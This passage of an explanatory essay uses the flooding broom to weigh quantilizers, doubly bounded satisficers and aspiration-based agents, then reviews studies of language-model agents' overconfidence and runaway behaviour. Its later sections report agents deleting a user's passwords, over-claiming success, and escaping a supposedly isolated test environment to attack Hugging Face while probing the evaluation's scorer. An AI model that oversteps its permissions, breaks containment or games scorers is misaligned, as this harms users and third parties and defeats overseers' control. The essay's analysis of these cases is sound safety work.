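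Much of the recent theory measures something weaker than Taylor's bound. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, showed that best-of-*n* gives essentially the best trade-off between how often its answers beat the original model's and how far it moves from that model. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) cautions that existing arguments for its optimality depend on assumptions about the structure of the language and reward models. Both works measure distance by the *KL divergence*,

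Σ *Q*(*a*) ln(*Q*(*a*) / γ(*a*))

which averages the logarithm of each increase instead of limiting the largest one. For a 0.01-quantilizer it equals ln 100, or about 4.61. But an agent that floods the workshop 38 percent of the time, and otherwise acts normally, has a divergence of only about 4.59, even though it has made a one-in-a-million plan 380,000 times more likely. A limit on KL divergence can therefore allow a disaster that a quantilizer with the same divergence would almost never choose.

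A designer who wants Taylor's guarantee from a language model also has to know how often the model does harm before any selection. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million test runs with no failures. Some current rates are much higher. Qu and colleagues found a rate of 17.1 percent for Claude Code without a stated boundary, and at that rate the bound for the best of six attempts is already above 100 percent.

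## Aiming for about 95 percent instead of at least 95 percent

A quantilizer makes the flood unlikely but never strikes it off the list. A ceiling on the probability of success would remove it outright. Suppose the broom may carry out a plan only if

0.94 ≤ P(full | *a*) ≤ 0.96

Of the broom's four plans, only the careful pour, at 0.96, now passes. The ceiling rules out the flood because it is too likely to succeed. It rules out pour and check, at 0.99, for the same reason, even though checking the water is harmless. Since the ceiling rules out plans this likely to succeed regardless of what makes them reliable, it makes the broom safer only if near-certain plans tend to be drastic.

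### A satisficer with two bounds

Armstrong studied this kind of rule in *not all non maximisers become maximisers*. His *doubly bounded satisficer* has a utility function *U* and two bounds, *q* and *r*, and it takes actions that keep its expected utility between them:

*q* ≤ E[*U*] ≤ *r*

An ordinary satisficer can accept a maximising successor, but for an agent that aims for about 95 percent, the successor's expected utility can be too high. A broom that turned into a maximiser would fill the cauldron with probability 0.9999, which is almost 0.04 above the range. Armstrong claims only that the agent doesn't become a maximiser "directly", and he doesn't offer it as a useful design. For example, an agent that knows exactly what every policy will bring about can still become a maximiser of a new score, which is 1 when *U* lies between the bounds and 0 otherwise.

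He tests the agent on a small game in which it sees two random numbers between 0 and 1 and takes one as its utility. Choosing at random gives an average of 1/2, so an agent with bounds just around 1/2 doesn't need to choose carefully. Always taking the larger number gives 2/3, the highest possible average, so an agent with bounds just around 2/3 has to behave almost exactly like a maximiser. The same would be true of a broom whose best available plan had a 0.95 chance of success, and the ceiling would make no difference.

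In a third case, the agent takes the larger number if both are above 1/2 and otherwise picks at random. Both are above 1/2 a quarter of the time, and the larger then averages 5/6. Half the time one number is above and one below, and a random pick averages 1/2. In the remaining quarter both are below, and the average is 1/4. Altogether,

¼ × 5/6 + ½ × ½ + ¼ × ¼ = 25/48 ≈ 0.52

Armstrong gives 19/48, apparently because he used 1/3 instead of 5/6, but that would be worse than picking at random every time. His point still holds with the corrected figure. This policy suits an agent with bounds around 25/48, and it doesn't maximize any natural utility function.

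The bounds also create odd reasons to seek or avoid information. The broom described earlier thinks its bucket has a two-thirds chance of being sound, which gives the careful pour a 0.96 chance of success. If it inspects the bucket, that chance becomes either 0.99 or 0.90, both outside the range. A broom that reconsiders its plan after every discovery therefore has a reason not to look, unless it can rewrite itself beforehand. Armstrong notes that an agent with this ability loses nothing by learning more, since it can become an agent that ignores what it learns.

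The effect is clearer if the acceptable values have a gap between them. Suppose Mickey would accept the broom either refusing, which has a 0 chance of success, or pouring, which has a 0.95 chance. A broom that chooses between them based on the weather report has an overall chance somewhere between 0 and 0.95, which is unacceptable even though either action alone would be acceptable.

### Passing the target along

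Since 2023, Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and a group of mostly volunteer researchers have developed agents that aim for a value or a range, which they call an *aspiration*. *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (Heitzig, 2024), a series of posts, describes the ideas behind their project, SatisfIA. In one of the project's examples, the makers of an AI that manages the climate should tell it to keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering world GDP, rather than to maximise some complicated function of warming and GDP.

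In the simplest version, the agent aims at one quantity, such as the number of apples it brings home or the probability of a full cauldron. Before starting, it uses its model of the world to calculate the lowest and highest average result it could still reach from every situation and after every action. Then, at each step, it does the following.

1. It gives every action a target. This is the current target if the action can still lead to it, and otherwise the nearest value that the action can lead to.
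2. It picks one action whose target is no higher than the current one, and another whose target is no lower.
3. It chooses between the two at random, with odds that make their targets average out to the current target.
4. When it sees what has happened, it sets a new target at the same relative height within the range that is now possible.

If *E* is the chosen action's target, *L* and *H* are the ends of that action's range, and *l* and *h* are the ends of the new range, the last step sets the new target to

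*E*′ = *l* + (*h* − *l*) × (*E* − *L*) / (*H* − *L*)

Suppose the broom is about to lift a bucket that is equally likely to be sound or leaky. Its later choices can give it any chance of success from 0.59 to 0.99 if the bucket is sound, and from 0.53 to 0.93 if it is leaky. Before the broom lifts the bucket, its range is the average of these two, 0.56 to 0.96, and a target of 0.95 is 97.5 percent of the way up that range.

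| Bucket | Possible range | New target |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.59 to 0.99 | 0.59 + 0.40 × 0.975 = 0.98 |
| Leaky | 0.53 to 0.93 | 0.53 + 0.40 × 0.975 = 0.92 |

The two new targets average 0.95. A broom with a fixed target of 0.95 could not meet it with the leaky bucket, because the most it can reach is 0.93. Adjusting the target also removes the broom's reason to avoid looking at its bucket.

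The average result is guaranteed to equal the original target exactly if the target was within reach and the agent's model gives the right probabilities. The third step preserves the average because the agent sets the odds to do so. The fourth step preserves it because every possible new situation gets a target at the same relative height. One can then prove the guarantee by working backwards from the end of the job.

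*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for several quantities at once, with a target region instead of a target number. The proof assumes a finite number of situations, an agent that can always tell which one it is in, and no way of returning to a situation after leaving it. The computing time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between situations. That is efficient for a planning method, but a real workshop has an enormous number of possible transitions.

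To find the top of its range, the agent has to work out how a maximiser would act. It may even have to act like one, because if it takes an action that can't quite lead to the current target, it must do as well as possible from then on. Designers can limit this by replacing the two extremes with more moderate reference policies, as long as the target lies between them.

### One job in ten done worse on purpose

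Now suppose the broom has only two plans, with chances of success of 0.99 and 0.60, and a target of exactly 0.95. It must use the better plan with a probability *p* such that

0.99*p* + 0.60(1 − *p*) = 0.95
*p* = 0.35 / 0.39 ≈ 0.90

The broom deliberately uses the worse plan about one time in ten. Over a thousand jobs, it leaves about 9 cauldrons empty in the 897 or so where it uses the better plan, and about 41 empty in the other 103. That makes 50 empty cauldrons, when Mickey could have had 10 by letting the broom use the better plan every time. If the better plan does no harm, he gains nothing from the 40 extra failures.

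The guarantee also provides little assurance about any single job. The broom's random choice determines whether today's cauldron has a 0.99 or a 0.60 chance of being full. This would be a problem in aircraft maintenance, for example, because some aircraft would have only a 0.60 chance of being serviced properly, even if the average came out right.

The designers intend the guarantee for repeated tasks. A household that wants about 21 apples a week can use last week's surplus to cover this week's shortage. In the comments under *Aspiration-based Q-Learning* (Dumas and Heitzig, 2023), a reader worried that a powerful agent would try unreasonably hard to make hitting its target likely. The reply was that the agent is indifferent to the probability of hitting the target exactly and only needs the right average over many trials. That answers the worry about endless effort, but the right average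 does little for a user who needs one particular cauldron full.

A better defence is that it is odd to cap the probability of success. Dima and colleagues do not assume that more of a quantity is always better, and it often isn't for temperatures or stocks of apples, but a higher chance of doing a harmless job properly is better. Their method allows a target range from 0.95 up to the highest achievable value, so the designer can leave the top open. The agent then starts as a satisficer. Because its target range can shrink and shift along the way, it may later have a ceiling below the maximum, and so avoid maximising in some situations where an ordinary satisficer still could.

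For the broom, it makes more sense to limit the amount of water. Mickey could ask for an average of 95 litres in a 100-litre cauldron. But the broom could meet that target by bringing 190 litres half the time and nothing the other half. In a more alarming example from Heitzig's group, an AI told to restore the average temperature of pre-industrial times chooses at random between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. To discourage this, the group proposes that the agent prefer actions whose results vary little.

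### Floods inside the range

The ceiling doesn't reliably prevent the flood either. In the earlier example of the leaky bucket and the full millpond, pour and check succeeds with probability 0.90 and the flood with probability 0.9999. No single plan falls between 0.94 and 0.96, but the broom can reach about 0.95 by tossing a coin to choose between these two. It would then flood the workshop half the time, compared with every time under the original threshold rule.

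Any plan that is too reliable can pass if the broom adds a chance of failure. It could roll a twenty-sided die, do nothing on a 1 and flood the workshop on every other number. Its probability of success would then be

0.95 × 0.9999 ≈ 0.95

The same trick again allows a maximising successor, because a broom that switches on a maximiser after nineteen rolls out of twenty stays within Armstrong's bounds. The ceiling limits how often the job succeeds, but not what the broom does to the workshop when it succeeds.

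A ceiling can also make the broom work against its own job. If Mickey wakes up and offers to help, the careful pour may become 99 percent reliable. To get back into the range, the broom has to turn him away, spill some water, or decide at random whether to do the job. A narrow range makes this worse because the broom must then know and control its chance of failure precisely.

Many different policies can meet a target, whereas usually only a few maximise a score. Heitzig's group wants to use this freedom to choose safer actions, rather than rely on the target alone for safety. In Dima and colleagues' version for a single quantity, the agent picks one action freely from the whole list. If that action would push the average off target, the agent mixes in just enough of a second action that pushes it the other way. Designers can base the first choice on any safety criteria, including impact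 measures, but the second action may still be one they would rather avoid.

One of their criteria is *disordering potential*, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried, or if it broke down. With *H*(*s*, *a*) as the potential that remains after action *a*, counting any randomness in what the action itself brings about, the potential of situation *s* is

*H*(*s*) = ln Σₐ exp(*H*(*s*, *a*))

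A broom that can only carry one bucket or leave it has a potential of ln 2, or about 0.7. In a control room where it can open or shut eight sluice gates in turn, its potential is ln 2⁸, or about 5.5. A broom that prefers low potential would tend to stay out of the control room, even if it had no plan to open the gates. Another criterion favors actions close to a default policy, perhaps one learned from watching people do similar work.

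Dima and colleagues advise against simply minimising such measures, since this would bring back the dangers of optimisation. Their agent chooses an action with probability proportional to

exp(−β Σⱼ αⱼ *g*ⱼ(*a*))

where each *g*ⱼ scores one kind of risk, αⱼ is its weight, and β sets how strongly the agent favors low scores. They argue that an action chosen at random from the adequate ones is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. That depends on how the designers list the actions, as the 1,023 ways to seize a factory showed.

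Choosing the criteria is hard because ones meant to prevent extreme actions can still lead to them. Heitzig's group imagined an agent that has a week to collect fourteen apples and can pick or eat up to six a day. A criterion for keeping its targets near the middle of what was still possible led it to pick the maximum on the first two days. Another, for keeping each day's change in the stock moderate, led it to pick nothing for four days, and it then had to pick six on each of the last two.

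The most useful response to the flood problem is to limit the probability of a flood directly. Dima and colleagues show how to set a minimum probability for each event the user wants and a maximum for each one the user doesn't. Mickey could require at least a 0.95 chance of a full cauldron and at most a 0.001 chance of a flood. As with the earlier limit on impact, a broom with a leaky bucket would find the order impossible and could wake him. This version needs no upper limit on the probability of success, and the die no longer helps, but it protects only against the events someone thought to list.

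Some readers told Heitzig that maximising was never the main problem, because any highly capable agent whose goals differ from people's is dangerous. He answered that giving up maximisation is necessary for safety but not sufficient. To address the problem of the maximising helper, Jacobs, Heitzig and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Aspiration-based designs 1: Informal introduction* that a non-maximising agent would need a further rule against causing others to maximise. They put this beyond the project's scope for now.

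### What the experiments found

The first experiments came from Clément Dumas's two-month internship under Heitzig in 2023. The two adapted Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent learns by trial and error how much reward to expect from each action. Their first agent always aimed for a fixed fraction of the way between the worst and best available actions. In a game of pulling levers for random rewards, halving the fraction halved the result. In a boat race on a small grid, the result appeared to vary quadratically with the fraction, so a user couldn't tell in advance what result a given fraction would produce.

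The agent then received a target for the whole game. Subtracting each reward from the target as it arrives is a simple way to update it, but this can leave an impossible target. If the target is ten apples and the agent happens to find twelve, it would then have to aim for minus two. Rescaling the target to the possible range avoids this in theory, but simple subtraction gave more stable results.

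Rescaling requires accurate estimates. Ordinary Q-learning can find the best action as long as it ranks the actions correctly, even if all its estimates are too low, but an agent that uses low estimates to rescale its target misjudges what it can achieve. In the lever game, the agents began each round by taking the most rewarding actions and overshot their target. Later in training, they learned to avoid reward towards the end of each round, which brought their average back down. This is a small, real example of an agent working to limit its own success, though here the cause was poor estimates early in training.

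Learning the ends of the range separately helped. The estimates were still too low after 100,000 training steps, but after a million steps, rescaling matched subtraction in the lever game and the boat race. Rescaling did badly on a third task, which only required crossing an empty grid. Dumas and Heitzig describe the results as promising for the lever game and disappointing in more complex settings.

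Jacobs and colleagues then turned from learning to planning with a known model of the world. They also worked on the assumption that programmers must write the decision procedure themselves and not let it emerge from training. This rules out an agent made of a single large neural network, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to a language model that is merely told to aim for 95 percent.

The simulations by Dima and colleagues mainly tested how much work it takes to set up the planning method. Each randomly generated world had ten steps, two actions per step and two possible outcomes per action, which gives over a million possible endings. The researchers ran a thousand simulations for each number of target quantities from one to eight. With *d* quantities, the method needed on average fewer than 2*d* + 1 trial policies to find suitable reference points, or fewer than 17 for eight quantities.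 They also recorded a sample run on a five-by-five grid, in which the agent's final target was still inside the original region.

These simulations support the claim that the method is practical in small worlds, but they didn't test whether its agents do less damage than maximisers. In January 2026, the SatisfIA project's page listed experiments in safety gridworlds among its methods but gave no results.

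## Language-model agents that judge whether their own task is done

Mickey's broom runs a program that scores plans and picks one, so a designer can program it to stop at 95 percent confidence. The AI agents that people use in 2026 are instead built around a language model, which developers first train to predict text and then train further by rewarding useful behaviour. An ordinary program gives the model its instructions, carries out the action the model writes (such as running a command or sending an email), adds the result to the text, and runs the model again. The cycle usually ends when the model writes that the job is done.

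A language-model agent can judge that its task is done without any part of the system calculating the probability of success. If a user types "stop when you are 95 percent sure", that sentence is more text that influences what the model writes next. Only experiments can show whether the instruction works like a threshold.

### Does the broom describe a language model?

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, claimed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had made part of the broom's problem look easier than MIRI had suggested. This part, the *value identification problem*, is to write down a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person can. Mickey's complete list of values would be such a function. Barnett thought GPT-4 was close to providing one, because people can ask it about an outcome and get a sensible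 judgement that they can read and check. It also generally did what he meant rather than what he literally said. He did not expect near-future AI systems to "fail dramatically" at filling a cauldron.

Barnett argued that MIRI had described two hard problems, specifying what people value and getting a machine to pursue it, and that the first now looked easier. As evidence that MIRI had once taken the first problem seriously, he cited the talk in which Soares called the flooding broom "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. He did not claim that MIRI had expected AI to misunderstand human values, or that GPT-4 cares about them.

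Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who had worked with Yudkowsky and Soares on their main write-ups of the example, replied that it had never been about understanding the word "fill". The difficulty was that nobody can write down a ranking of outcomes that would lead a machine maximising it to fill the cauldron without doing serious harm, even though the task seems simple. He and his colleagues had hoped this would annoy some reader enough to solve it with new mathematics. A neural network that filled a real bucket would not have answered their question, which was about powerful systems that plan strategically and understand their own situation. Bensinger conceded that the cartoon had caused confusion.

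Another participant instead remembered MIRI saying repeatedly that nobody knew how to direct a general-purpose AI to do simple everyday jobs without its trying to take over the world. He considered GPT-4 roughly such an AI and said it now did these jobs. Others pointed out that engineers already train systems to do small jobs with little impact, so any theory that implies this is impossible must be wrong somewhere. They expected MIRI to answer that the training will stop working once systems can devise plans too complicated for people to supervise. Nobody in the exchange could settle whether it will. Researchers can usually test a training method on small models first, but this is reassuring only if the method still works on much larger ones.

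The two sides are partly discussing different problems. Barnett's evidence concerns the incomplete score. A language model can tell Mickey that he would hate a wet floor even if he never mentions the floor, which is real progress on a problem that once seemed to require an endless list of everything he cares about. This doesn't show that a machine could safely maximise the model's judgement, because selecting strongly for a high score tends to exploit the judge's mistakes, as best-of-*n* sampling shows. But Bensinger's reply gives no reason to think that present agents maximise anything. Researchers have to test these agents on tasks to find out whether they do too much, too little or about the right amount.

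### How sure agents are and how often they are right

An instruction to stop at 95 percent confidence works only if the agent can tell when it has succeeded. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro. In each task, an agent has to fix or extend existing software, and automatic tests decide whether the change works. The changes average 107 lines across about four files. Three models attempted the tasks. After each attempt, a second agent built on the same model estimated the probability that the attempt had succeeded. This second agent could explore the files but could not edit them or see the test results.

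| Model | Actual success | Estimate before the attempt | Estimate after it | Estimate after it, when told to look for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Every average estimate is too high, by between 20 and 77 points. A 95 percent instruction depends most on the cases in which the agent is nearly certain, and Gemini did worst in those. When its estimate was near 100 percent, the change worked only about 20 percent of the time. A broom this overconfident would stop pouring and report success when about four cauldrons in five were not full. Stopping too early is less dangerous than flooding the room for most jobs. The experiment did not cover estimates of harm, but an agent would be dangerous if it underestimated the chance of a burst pipe as badly as these agents underestimated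 the chance of a failed repair.

The agents' confidence also depended on when they were asked. Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates when an attempt was a quarter, half and three quarters complete. Confidence fell during 97 percent of Claude's attempts and 71 percent of GPT's. At the three-quarter mark, Claude's average was 17 percent, ten points below its real success rate, but it averaged 61 percent when it reviewed finished changes. The drop in confidence was almost useless as a warning because it was about as large in attempts that succeeded as in those that failed.

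To measure how well the estimates tell good work from bad, one successful and one failed attempt are picked at random, and the score is how often the successful one has the higher estimate. Guessing would score 50 percent. Estimates made after the attempt scored 58 percent for GPT, 55 for Claude and 51 for Gemini. Estimates made beforehand, with less information, did slightly better for all three models, although with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a finished change looks plausible and reassures the reviewer. In one failed attempt, an agent had added a new field to the list of data that a library website fetches, and the ordinary reviewer gave the change an 85 percent chance of success. A reviewer told to find bugs noticed that another part of the program would still leave the field out of its response, and gave the change a 25 percent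 chance.

Looking for bugs did not help every model in this way. It lowered GPT's estimates by almost the same amount for good and bad changes, so a simple statistical correction of the original estimates gave better calibration. But calibration alone is not enough. An agent that said "35 percent" about every attempt would be perfectly calibrated if it succeeded 35 percent of the time, but its estimates would not help anyone decide which attempts to accept. Under the threshold rule it would never find an acceptable plan, and under a rule to keep working until confident it would never stop. Correcting an agent's overconfidence without giving it better evidence could therefore turn an agent that quits too early into one that keeps working indefinitely.

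Using more models to check the first did little good either. In 87 percent of cases, all three models agreed before the attempt on whether the task would succeed, but they were right in only 13 percent of those cases. When told to look for problems, they agreed in 44 percent of cases and were right in 38 percent of those. The models seem to share many of their mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

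The tasks were hard, which limits how far the results apply to easy ones like filling a cauldron. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten can't overestimate its average success rate by more than ten percentage points. All three companies have also released newer models since.

Unlike overconfidence about a finished task, overconfidence about a plan tends to prolong the work. *ResearchGym* (2026), which tested agents on problems from real AI research, describes one that had to improve how a learning program stores and reuses its past experience. The agent wrote that its "pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17 and the method it was supposed to beat scored 3,395. It made such statements after changing code or starting a new job, before it had checked any results. When results were poor, agents in these tests blamed the settings or the length of training and kept adjusting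 a method that did not work. The threshold rule relies on forecasts, so an agent like this could accept a hopeless plan with 95 percent confidence and spend days on it.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted failures that users reported after handing work to agents. It attributed 237 cases, or 3.6 percent, to agents that expressed more certainty than they should have, and another 33 to agents that rated their own output too favourably. These figures don't measure how often agents wrongly claim to have finished, because people report only the failures they notice.

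### The evidence that 95 percent requires

Bayes' theorem gives an idea of how good an agent's checks would have to be. GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded on 35 percent of the tasks, so the odds on a given change before anyone checks it are 0.35 to 0.65, or about 0.54 to 1. To raise them to 19 to 1, or 95 percent, the check has to multiply them by

19 / (0.35/0.65) ≈ 35

which means that a good change must pass the check at least 35 times as often as a bad one. The figure is about 51 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 67 for Gemini 3 Pro, because they started from lower success rates. A model that rereads finished work comes nowhere near this, given how little its estimates differ between good and bad changes.

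A good set of automatic tests might let an agent reach 95 percent confidence that its task is done. Suppose the tests pass every good change and one in forty bad ones. At GPT's success rate of 35 percent, 1,000 attempts would produce 350 good changes that pass and about 16 bad ones that pass. If the agent reports success whenever the tests pass, 95.6 percent of those reports would be correct.

Mistaken passes become a problem if the agent can try again. Suppose it can always do 35 of 100 tasks and never do the other 65, and on each task it keeps producing new changes until one passes. Each attempt at an impossible task has another one-in-forty chance of passing by mistake.

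| Attempts allowed per task | Bad changes that pass, on average | Share of "done" reports that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 96% |
| 3 | 4.8 | 88% |
| 10 | 14.5 | 71% |
| 100 | 59.8 | 37% |

An ideal Bayesian agent would avoid this. It would take each failed attempt as evidence that the task was beyond it, and would trust a pass on the tenth attempt less than a pass on the first. An agent that simply treats "the tests pass" as 95 percent confidence would not make that adjustment, and the longer it persisted the less its reports would be worth. For such an agent, a limit on the number of attempts does more to keep the 95 percent honest than any instruction about confidence. (The example assumes that bad changes pass independently of one another. If the tests have one fixed blind spot, an agent may find it sooner.)

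In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) tried to predict success from the numbers that a language model computes internally as it works. One of their methods tracks how these numbers change over a whole task, and the other reads them when the model chooses an action. On interactive tasks in Bash, SQL and Python, with three models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, both methods consistently beat predictions based on the text the models produced or on the sequence of events. The largest model had only about 14 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the systems that companies deploy.

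If it does hold, a separate program could read the model's internal numbers and decide when the agent may stop. Its designers would have to keep that reading out of the agent's reward. Otherwise training would favour whatever internal numbers looked like success, and the reading would become another sensor the agent could fool.

### Models that have a target to hold

Overconfidence explains why an agent might stop too soon. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tests whether language models can also go too far, even when the goal has an explicit limit. The experiments borrow *homeostasis* from biology, where a body keeps quantities such as temperature within a range and too much is as bad as too little. In the simplest test, a model has to keep a level near a target. At each step it sees the current state and a reward for its last action, then writes how much to consume, which raises the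 level. Random events also push the level up or down. If the level is too high, the model only has to consume nothing and wait.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose gave the job to two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in ten runs of 100 steps each. With a single level, both models largely succeeded, and their rare failures did not involve runaway growth. Of these experiments, this single-level test is the closest to the case of one broom filling one cauldron.

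The failures came when the models had to maintain two independent levels, each with a target of 100. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both close to their targets for about 40 steps. It then began to consume slightly too much of the second resource at nearly every step, and the second level finished 227 above its target. In another run, from step 31 onwards, it raised its consumption by five units at almost every step, from 15 to 20 to 25 and eventually to 325. The second level ended 10,978 above its target, while the first was off by 3.

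GPT-4o mini overshot its target as the broom did, but for a different reason. The broom keeps pouring because each bucket raises its score, whereas GPT-4o mini's reward fell as it moved further from the target, and the text it was given showed both the excess and the reward. A maximiser of the stated goal would not have acted this way. The abstract of *BioBlue* says that the failures "systematically resemble runaway optimisers", but Pihlakas and Kuriakose say in the paper that they are describing behaviour and not making claims about its mechanism.

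They suggest that the models may fall back on a general habit of maximising, or may have trouble keeping track of two goals. They also suggest that a model may copy the pattern of its own recent actions, because it learned to continue text. This fits the most extreme run rather well, since a text predictor would continue a sequence like 15, 20, 25, 30 with 35. The models did not strictly need to see their past actions to do these tasks, so researchers could test this explanation by hiding the history.

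The other tests also cast doubt on a general tendency to maximise. When the models had to harvest a resource that grows back, Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much for the best long-term yield, but GPT-4o mini let the stock reach its maximum and then took too little. In another test, a model could gather ten units per step, split between two goods, each of which became less valuable the more of it the model had. Claude 3.5 Haiku soon gathered only one good and finished one run with 1,076 units of it and 154 of the other. A reminder to keep the two balanced improved the results but did not eliminate such failures.

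It is unclear how common these failures are, because *BioBlue* reports selected runs and no overall failure rates. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, an informal account of the same work by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, reports that the models succeeded to the end in some runs but usually did not recover once they had gone wrong. The models tested are also old by the standards of 2026.

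*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) tested a related question, whether models stick with a goal after switching would have been better. It adapted a game in which players choose one kind of sea animal and try to fill a net with it. Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro persisted about as much as people do, while other models were at the extremes. Sticking with an unfinished goal is different from carrying on after finishing, but these large differences suggest that language models shouldn't be treated as a single kind of agent.

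The runaway levels suggest that choosing a different number would not fix the 95 percent rule. The instructions already contained a limit, and the model followed it for dozens of steps before drifting away from it. It could drift away from "stop at 95 percent" just as easily. If the limit matters, the designers should put it in the ordinary program that surrounds the model, which could block any request to consume more once the level was above 100. A program can easily check a number on a scale, but a goal like a tidy office is harder because the program would first have to detect that the job was done.

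### Certain about the wrong job

Agents can also finish the right job and do something else as well. If the 12.8 percent of successful runs with unauthorised changes in *Task Success Is Not Enough* count as failures, the office agents' success rate falls from 89.2 percent to

0.892 × (1 − 0.128) ≈ 0.78

The test's ambiguous requests inflate the gap somewhat, but an agent with perfectly accurate confidence about the goal could still be about eleven points too confident about what the user really wanted. An instruction to be 95 percent sure has to specify what the agent should be sure of, and most users who say "done" probably mean that the agent has done what they really wanted.

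Few of these extra changes look like attempts to become more certain. Claude Code had apparently misjudged how far its permission went when it deleted the only copy of some passwords while tidying a folder. It did not need to delete them to be confident that the folder was tidy. A confidence limit is meant for agents that keep working because of a small remaining doubt, and this agent might have reported 99 percent confidence after the deletion. Qu and colleagues found that a written statement of what the agent was allowed to do did help.

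A confidence limit might even make agents overstep more often on difficult jobs, just as the broom with the leaky bucket could reach the required confidence only by causing a flood. If an agent can reach 95 percent only by using a password it finds in a folder, it has a reason to use that password. None of these experiments compared agents with and without a confidence limit, so the size of this effect is unknown.

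### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious case of agents exceeding their task came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (2026), a commentary published by the Foundation for American Innovation on 12 August, compared the incident to Goethe's broom. It reported that the agents were looking for the answer key to the evaluation and had been on the open internet for six days before anyone detected them.

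METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, published an independent investigation two weeks later. It differed on the motive, judging that the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked rather than at stealing the answers. By its count, about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part.

Nobody has tested whether a confidence limit would have prevented the attack, so any answer is inference. METR's account makes the comparison with the broom closer. Unlike a thief who steals the answers without doing the job, the broom has filled the cauldron, but if it is unsure whether Mickey will count it as full, it has a reason to find out how he checks. If some of the agents had already done most of what the evaluation asked and were trying to settle a last doubt about their score, a 95 percent limit could have taken away their reason to continue.

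It could also have done the reverse. Suppose an agent is 99 percent sure that its work meets the task as written, but only 90 percent sure that the scorer tests what the task says. If it is bound to fail whenever the scorer tests something else, its chance of a passing score is

0.99 × 0.90 ≈ 0.89

This is below 95 percent, so an agent told to reach 95 percent confidence in its score has to keep working, and the obvious way to raise its confidence is to study the scorer. If the agent had been 97 percent sure of the scorer, the result would have been 0.96 and it could have stopped. If the limit had applied to the task itself, the agent could have stopped in both cases, because it was 99 percent sure the task was done. But developers often train agents on the verdicts of automatic scorers, and such an agent may act as though its task were to get a good verdict, regardless of the instruction.

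Even an agent that could have stopped would not have been forbidden to attack, since the threshold rule accepts drastic plans as readily as modest ones. The number of agents makes this worse. If each of 1,200 agents independently had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting such an attack, the chance that at least one of them would start it is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70

and these agents were not independent, because they exchanged messages and could draw one another in. A rule that makes one broom fairly safe may be far too weak for a thousand brooms that work side by side.

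A firm limit on what the agents could reach would probably have mattered more than a limit on their confidence. OpenAI had meant the isolated environment to be that limit, but it failed. The Foundation for American Innovation says that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot also reported that their systems had broken out of containment, and that the UK's AI Security Institute documented ten cases in which AI systems took unsanctioned actions on the internet during its tests.
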